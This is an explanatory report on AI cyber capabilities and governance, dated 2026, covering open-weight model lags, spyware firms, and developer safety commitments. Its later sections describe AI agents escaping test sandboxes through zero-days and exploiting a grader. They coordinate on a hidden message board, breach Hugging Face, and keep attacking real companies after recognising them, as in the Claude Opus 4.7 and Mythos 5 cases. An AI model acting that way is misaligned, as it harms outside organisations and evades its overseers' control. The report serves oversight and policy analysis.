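Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Fasano and colleagues put it in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits by themselves, and wrote that such models "have now arrived". On Epoch's index, however, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of that size is not conclusive.

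The evidence is stronger for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company released on 23 October and whose weights it published in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither could complete Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models had solved (Martin, 2026).

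There were too few attempts for Kimi's small leads to be meaningful, but the two models are clearly close. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April. But AISI regards Mythos 5 as the best closed model of June, so a model that matches it has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

| What became available | When | Time after 7 April |
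|---|---|---|
| A second developer's closed model at a similar level (GPT-5.5) | 30 April, the date of AISI's result | 23 days |
| A model of the same class for the public, with safeguards (Fable 5) | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| An open-weight model that Anthropic puts in the same class (GLM-5.3) | Late August | Nearly 5 months |
| An open-weight model that matches Mythos 5 in AISI's tests (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | November | About 7 months |

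### What the estimate leaves out

Past lags are a weak basis for a forecast. AISI warned in July that its figure could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Open models did repeat it on schedule, but that is only one case. The estimates also cover only released models, so they leave out theft, models that governments or companies keep private, and incidents like the reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April.

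Even for released models, the lag may be shorter than measured. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and acknowledges that its results probably understate what they can do. The open models are also cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

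The scores are also a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker can use. They are mostly for closed models with the safeguards switched off, but a criminal who signs up as a customer gets the model with them on. For that person, the release of a comparable open model matters much more than a few points on an index. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. That difference is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and more determined attackers might have done better against Claude.

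A lag of several months can give defenders less than several months of safety, because publishing a fix can itself help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a security fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws early helps defenders much less if the fixes then take weeks to reach users.

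### Filtering the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot took the unusual step of removing material about cyberattacks from its training, so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the curbs with the model, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking.

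Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved 33.3%. The score therefore rose by about 48 points instead of 57, which means the cuts removed roughly a sixth of the improvement.

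AISI attributes the rise in hacking ability largely to general progress in programming and in working without supervision, which would explain this. A model that can read a large program, work out why it crashes and test its own fixes already has most of the skills it needs to write an exploit. A developer can remove texts about attacks from the training data, but removing the programming skill would ruin the product. Moonshot advertised that skill, saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

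This is only one experiment, however, and Moonshot used its own test. It is also a poor trial of filtering in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. If Moonshot filtered only the added training data, the model kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks. A developer that filtered all its data from the beginning might get a larger effect, though it would face the same problem with programming skill.

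Moonshot met its aim according to its own measurements, but not according to AISI's. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, which would mean Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing that attackers could not already download. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. AISI also reported that the model did not refuse any cyber task, and that testers did not need to modify it or trick it into helping.

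Still, the episode suggests that developers outside the American system of voluntary commitments take some care. Moonshot accepted a lower test score than it could have claimed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in a small version of Project Glasswing.

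But Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and after the two weeks it published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. These companies took some care, but far less than their models' abilities warranted. Anthropic's head start was possible only because a cautious company built such a model first. If Z.ai had been first and had behaved as it did in August, defenders would have had a two-week head start.

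### Why safeguards on downloadable models are weaker

A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, ban users, and screen inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers. If someone gets around one of these safeguards, the company can fix it the same day.

AISI notes that these options are gone for good once the weights are public. Only the model's refusals remain, and retraining can often remove them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals without retraining, by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

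Filtering training data attracts interest despite Moonshot's modest result because it is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights. The protection then doesn't depend on a refusal that users can switch off. A determined user could still train the missing material back in, but that takes more skill and effort than rewording a request.

The size of the best open models offers some practical protection. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and needs much more hardware than a home computer has. Many users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor them. But an attacker can look for a host that does not scrutinize its users, and a well-funded group can buy or rent its own machines. Cost is not a major obstacle either, since AISI estimated that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

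### The case for open release

Supporters of open models also have strong arguments, many of which AISI accepts. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to their own work and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Open models also help defenders, as one did when Hugging Face responded to the OpenAI break-in.

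Downloading a model also means nobody can take it away, which matters a good deal outside the United States. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A security team in another country that had built its defences around Mythos would have suddenly lost access to it.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies provide the computing power and helps the model spread beyond Moonshot's service. Critics have commercial interests too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according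 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI loses business whenever a customer switches to a free model.

In June 2026, withholding models could still give defenders months to prepare. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, completed an average of only 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and an open model that matched Mythos 5 was still months away. Some commentators had nonetheless concluded that withholding models was no longer worthwhile. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that month that open-weight models had closed the gap and that organisations should concentrate on their defences. He was right that the ability to carry out such attacks would spread, but organisations could strengthen their defences while companies delayed releases.

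Most of the benefits of openness would also remain if a developer delayed publishing a model for a few months while software makers used it to look for flaws in their own products. The delay would hurt the developer, which would lose ground to any rival that did not wait, and defenders who cannot get access to the closed models in the meantime. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight equivalents of today's leading closed models in 2027.

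## Would an AI company attack others on purpose?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public can still use it. In April 2026 Anthropic knew of thousands of unfixed flaws in software that other people relied on, and it could have used them for break-ins instead of reporting them. There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer deliberately using its own model to break into other people's systems unlawfully.

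The closest known incidents were not deliberate attacks by an AI company. A customer ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the breach as inadvertent, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because it monitors what its customers do. If a developer were the attacker, its own employees would be the ones reading the logs, and outsiders would probably learn of the attack only from a victim, a whistleblower or a leak. Courts and leaks have exposed several companies that already hack for money, so those companies are a better guide to what such a business looks like.

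### NSO Group and the spyware trade

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, and sells it to governments, which choose whom to spy on. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cited evidence that the two had supplied spyware to foreign governments, whose targets included officials, journalists and activists. The department also listed a Russian and a Singaporean company, which, according to Lawfare, it accused of trafficking in exploits.

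In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO over attacks on 1,400 of its users. Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* reports that the court found NSO had taken apart WhatsApp's code to learn how to install Pegasus unnoticed, and had repeatedly redesigned the spyware to get past security fixes. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO itself had broken the main US anti-hacking law. She had already ordered NSO to hand over Pegasus source code and rejected its argument that Israeli law excused it from most of that disclosure, according to Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an account by Meta's lawyers.

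The penalties were lighter than the findings might suggest. A jury awarded $168 million in 2025, but Hamilton cut that to about $4.4 million, reasoning that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. But the order does not bind NSO's customers or protect Meta's other products. An American investment group had recently bought control of NSO, according to CyberScoop. NSO has appealed against the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

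So a company can spend years on a US blacklist, lose in court and still find buyers. Its tools may also spread beyond the customers it chose. Eleven campaigning organisations filed Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of WhatsApp. It cites press reports that Pegasus was used against US diplomats and that Google had caught Russian state-linked hackers reusing exploits from the spyware sellers NSO and Intellexa.

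### Hack-for-hire firms and i-Soon

Hack-for-hire firms carry out break-ins themselves, often for private clients such as detectives working for one side in a lawsuit. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the Indian company BellTroX to attacks on thousands of people and hundreds of institutions, including American groups that campaign on climate change. BellTroX had kept operating after US prosecutors charged its director in an earlier hacking case in 2015. Meta removed the company's accounts from its platforms in 2021. In 2023 a New York court sentenced Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective who had hired hackers in India for his clients, to 80 months in prison, the heaviest known punishment in this trade.

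The Chinese company i-Soon worked for the state. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal documents online, including contracts, sales material and staff chats. A year later the US Justice Department charged eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon charged China's security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They said it did some of the hacking on request, but in other cases stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer among dozens of police and intelligence offices. None of the ten defendants was in custody when the department announced the charges. Britain sanctioned the company in December 2025.

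i-Soon is the most worrying precedent for AI. It was a small private company competing for government work, and it broke into systems speculatively because it expected to find a buyer. Cheap AI agents would suit that business very well. They would let a company try many more targets before it had a customer for any of them.

### When hacking for a government is lawful

Police and intelligence agencies also break into computers, and they buy tools and expertise from private companies. American law exempts authorised work by the country's own agencies. An AI developer that helps such an agency find flaws may therefore be acting legally.

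But working for a government does not make every break-in lawful. NSO claimed the immunity of foreign states, arguing that it was acting for them, and a US appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. That year, three former American intelligence and military staff agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges over hacking for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The operations served the Emirati government, but the three had no US licence for the work and some of their targets were American. Whether an operation is lawful depends on which country's law applies, who authorised it and whose computers were the target.

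In war, civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, scientific research and weapons production do not normally count. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) consider a civilian who gives a team of AI agents a goal and lets them choose the steps of a cyberattack. They argue that the existing test would class this person with the researchers and weapons makers, although the rule exists to identify people who personally join in. Their example is a volunteer hacker, but an engineer who launched such agents for an army would raise the same problem. The test covers only who may be attacked in a war, not whether the hacking was a crime.

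### What a frontier developer could gain

Hacking for money would be a poor business for a leading AI developer. At the highest price i-Soon charged per inbox, a developer would have to break into more than 13,000 inboxes to earn a billion dollars, and the largest developers earn much more than that legally.

Stealing a rival's weights would give an AI company a finished model, and stealing its research could save months of experiments. But there are safer ways to catch up. A company can hire a rival's staff or train on the answers of a rival's model, which may break the terms of service but doesn't require hacking. It can also wait for open-weight models, which have recently followed the best closed ones within months. Theft makes most sense for a company that is too far behind to compete and can't wait.

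State pressure is a more plausible motive, because it can lead a company to attack when it would never choose to on its own. China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work. Governments can also influence a company through contracts and export licences. Access Now's brief cites a New York Times report that Israel blocked sales of NSO's spyware to Ukraine and Estonia because it feared Russia's reaction, so NSO could not freely choose its customers even though it was a private company.

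Employees could also act alone. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US and its allies, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of such tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Williams had legitimate access to the components, as many people at an AI company would have to its models. Encrypting the weights does little to stop an employee who is allowed to run the model, especially a version with its safeguards switched off for testing. The company would have to monitor its staff as carefully as its customers.

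### What holds companies back, and when it stops working

Large Western developers have more to lose than NSO or i-Soon did. Their executives live in countries that could prosecute them. Their customers let the models read confidential files and write important software, so many would leave a company that had used those models to break into computers. Most of these developers also rent computing power from cloud companies, which could cut them off.

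AI weakens another restraint, the need for accomplices. A serious intrusion used to take a team, and any member could go to the police. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack without human help, so a single executive or engineer might now be able to carry out a serious intrusion alone.

Detection also deters attackers less than it seems to, because a victim who spots an attack must still prove who did it. WhatsApp had this problem when it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for violating the injunction. A Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts that resembled NSO's earlier testing and were linked to infrastructure known to be NSO's. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how it had spotted them, because spyware makers could use that information to hide better. In October 2026 the judge ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies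 WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, adds that Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. If Meta could not prove a violation by a company it had already beaten in court, a hospital would have little chance against an AI developer it had never dealt with.

How much these restraints matter depends on the company:

- A *small* firm has fewer customers to lose and needs less computing power, which it can buy outright or rent from a host that asks few questions.
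- A *failing* firm may already have lost its customers and investors, so the threat of losing them no longer deters it. Its managers may take risks that they would have refused when the business was healthy.
- A *state-backed* firm can escape nearly all of the restraints at once if the government is its main customer, provides its computers and refuses to extradite its staff. Sanctions may still cost it foreign business, but i-Soon's main customers were at home.

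None of these firms needs to develop a frontier model. A contractor like i-Soon could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a contractor is more likely to attack others deliberately than any leading developer is. Safety commitments by the leading developers would affect it mainly through which models those developers release and how well they guard the others.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

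However, leading developers do acquire knowledge that would be very useful to an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

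According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had made similar but less extensive disclosures to the government. The private discussions had been going on since the summer, so for months a few companies and officials knew about weaknesses that almost no one else knew about.

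A working attack on encryption would be even more tempting to misuse than a zero-day. Someone who can decode intercepted messages does not have to enter the victim's computer, and so leaves no trace there. The repair is also slow, because the flaw is in the mathematics and users must move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An employee with advance knowledge might have been able to profit without an attack, because cryptocurrency prices plunged during the week of warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

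Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published details of attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). These attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing the details carried little risk.

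This is good evidence that two leading developers will report a dangerous discovery when they could have kept it. But the outcome depended on the companies choosing to look for such weaknesses and report them, and on there being a government they were willing to trust. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was among the first to hear, both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so people in other countries had to hope that it would put defence first.

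The public had very little information. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive US systems to speed up their move to the new standards, without naming the algorithms affected. Caputo and colleagues write that even security experts struggled to judge the danger because of the mixed messages that week.

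Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much control the government has. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports of such a request. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but said they were adding safeguards against the development of new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would cover their internal models as well as the ones they sell.

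## Do companies with safety commitments prevent break-ins by their own models?

Safeguards on internal models matter even at a company whose leaders would never order an attack. In 2026, models from four companies that had published safety frameworks (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into other organisations' systems during tests. The best documented case is the Hugging Face breach in July, which OpenAI and Hugging Face have described in some detail.

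### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running two models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to persist at hard tasks and to work in groups. According to OpenAI's technical report, each copy of a model worked as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was meant to have no internet access.

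Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let those in the sandbox fetch it from an internal store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. The agents found zero-days in Artifactory and used them to send their own requests to the internet. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who says that an environment with such a connection was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit nuclear plants, which often have no physical link to the internet.

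The agents also used Artifactory as a message board, where they left notes for one another and shared passwords and methods of attack. OpenAI had intended them to work separately. The agents inferred from the internet that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed online and posted them for the others.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts and an application belonging to customers of other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*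 (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Such tampering could have spread the harm to many users.

The models gained nothing from the break-in, even as a way to cheat on the test. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating. But they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution because they had read online that the grader also checks how a model found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

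Some agents dropped out. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical" and declined to join, but another noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refusals could not stop the intrusion because many copies were running at once and sharing what they found.

### The alarms before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to send messages and move around the network, but the people on call decided the run could continue.

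On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. Staff investigating the crash found that agents had given themselves administrator powers. OpenAI removed the exposed passwords, blocked the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of the message board, even though another team had seen it in use in May.

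Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out suspicious patterns among routine alerts. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the hacking spree until after someone had notified the FBI, which is consistent with this timeline.

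OpenAI would probably have caught the agents if it had run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It already used them on many training runs. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company also found that giving the models the usual ChatGPT instructions and tools could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test.

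Some staff had reportedly foreseen the danger. The Financial Times interviewed more than half a dozen people for a report excerpted by OODA Loop. Some said OpenAI had been warned that its way of training models could lead to a runaway hacking incident, because models in earlier tests had escaped their environments and attempted real damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that its tests produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up, The Decoder reports.

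These sources are anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Booth's request for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented" and that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers. There had been earlier escapes, but none had damaged another company. In August OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its review also supported part of the reported warning. Cheating by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had rewarded it.

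### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found six in which the models had got into real systems. These runs involved three models and three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open.

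The three models behaved quite differently:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four separate runs it got into the real company's systems, and in one or more of them it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the target was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then stole and used.
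- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Its models used an open connection, while OpenAI's broke out through an unknown flaw. That is a fair distinction about how the models got out, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic's later assessment was harsher. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness worried the company most.

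Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the incidents when they happened, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing. Without the search, the incidents might never have been found.

### How often does this happen?

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a Claude model will hack somebody during a test. Four of the six runs came from the same unlucky choice of name, so they are closer to one accident than to four. Counting them as one leaves three incidents, which is too few for a precise estimate. Even if the three were independent, the true average number of incidents for a batch of this size could plausibly be anywhere from below one to nearly nine.

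The larger problem is that the figure combines how often a test environment has an open connection with how often a model attacks a real target when it has one. If most of the 141,006 runs had no open connection, or the model found its intended target without trouble in most of them, then a model that was stuck and had an open connection may have broken in quite often. A developer with a more reckless model could still have fewer break-ins if its test environments were better sealed.

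The count also depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic disclosed in September that its first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found them in August while gathering records for METR's planned independent review. They contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to hacking tests.

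These figures also do not apply to ordinary customers. The models in the tests had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public, which it says would have blocked this behaviour. Still, such break-ins happened several times over several months at a careful company without anyone noticing.

A count of break-ins also leaves out other ways a test can affect outsiders. In October 2026 the public learned that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any agency system. This was not hacking, because anyone can fill in the form, but it was still a failure to keep a test away from the real world. Enough false applications could waste officials' time or delay real applicants.

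### Did the commitments make any difference?

Safety commitments did not prevent break-ins by the companies' own models. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest-scoring safety frameworks in SaferAI's study, but both ran hacking tests without monitoring that they used elsewhere. Their protections were strongest for the models they sold, although their internal versions were more dangerous because they had fewer safeguards and, in some cases, greater abilities.

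OpenAI's framework was also too vague to settle whether the company's models had reached its "critical" level for hacking. One expert told Fortune that, on a plain reading, they had. But that level requires a model to find zero-days "of all severity levels", a phrase open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about it.

Safety commitments create some of the risk, because they require developers to find out what a model can do without restrictions. Even AISI, which has no product to sell, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, though Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. But a developer that skipped such tests would release a model without knowing whether it could hack. OpenAI's first incident, on 8 May, happened during training rather than in a hacking test. An agent tried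 to break into Artifactory because it could not open some linked files that it needed for a spreadsheet task.

There is better evidence that safety commitments helped after break-ins than that they prevented them, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The company searched for break-ins by its models even though no victim had complained and no journalist knew about them. It published three incidents within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure and later reported the one it had missed. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to search.

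OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence about its culture, because it could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system in their records. Still, OpenAI published much more than it needed to, including the alarms it had mishandled. It let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how its models had behaved and publish their findings separately. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have led staff to stop the test after the scanning on 27 June.

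Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a hacking test and attacked a real target. The letter dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, while Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on 6 August and Meta then confirmed it. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta did not name the victim.

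Willison quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini models broke into protected systems in three cases in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. Each time, the model stopped after it identified the systems as belonging to a real company. Google had known about the break-ins since July but said nothing until a journalist asked. It said it did not think they warranted public disclosure.

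| Developer | What its models got into | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, once Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, and a fourth case found later | Anthropic searched its records and published the results |
| Meta | One unnamed company | A brief statement, at about the time of a press report |
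| Google | Protected systems in three cases | Google confirmed the cases when a newspaper asked |

All four companies had made safety commitments, so those commitments cannot explain why only some were open. The example of another company may matter more. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI acted after Hugging Face had done so. Press attention also mattered, at least for Google. No law required OpenAI to disclose the breach when it did. Booth reports that the laws California and New York had passed by then applied only to far more destructive incidents. A lawsuit, a federal reporting mandate and several bills in Congress followed OpenAI's disclosure.

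### Developers that have reported nothing

Outsiders can't tell why a developer has no reported incidents. It may have sealed its tests properly, or it may not run such tests. It may also have had break-ins that it didn't notice, as Anthropic did until July, or that it knew about and kept quiet, as Google did until the newspaper contacted it.

Ranking developers by their known incidents is therefore misleading. Anthropic would rank poorly largely because it searched hard for incidents, while a company that deleted its transcripts or never read them would rank best. In July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's and Google's cases have since made a pattern more likely, but they are not a random sample of the industry. Irregular ran the tests in all of Anthropic's cases and in Meta's and Google's, so part of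 the pattern may come from one supplier's test environments.

Outsiders can discover only some of what developers leave out. Hugging Face, a technology company with an AI-assisted security team, could not tell which model had attacked it. A smaller victim might not detect the break-in at all. Researchers sometimes find traces that a developer has not reported. According to researchers cited by The Next Web, OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. Even the developers that have disclosed the most may therefore have given an incomplete account.

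A thorough search is also expensive. Anthropic's wider review flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer inspection, and The Next Web doubts that many other developers could do the same. It points out that companies have to report an incident only once they know about it. A reporting law on its own could therefore give developers a reason not to search.

Some developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no published safety framework when SaferAI assessed the industry in 2025. They have made no public promise to test for dangerous abilities, so their silence isn't evidence for or against break-ins by their models. A developer that wanted credit for a clean record could publish how many runs it searched, which ones it left out, and whether an outside evaluator checked the result.

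## Do voluntary safety commitments hold?

A developer that makes public promises at least gives outsiders something to check. Since 2023 the big AI companies have made several sets of promises, some to governments and some in their own safety frameworks. They have a fairly good record on promises that take little money or effort to keep, or that help sell their products. There is much less evidence that they have kept the promises that matter most for cyberattacks, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

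### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders.

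The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders had therefore promised nothing about its next model, even if that model was good at hacking. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from around the world agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of them did. By early 2025 it listed twelve frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. Six of the companies that had agreed had published nothing. Three were Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai), and the others were Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

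### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

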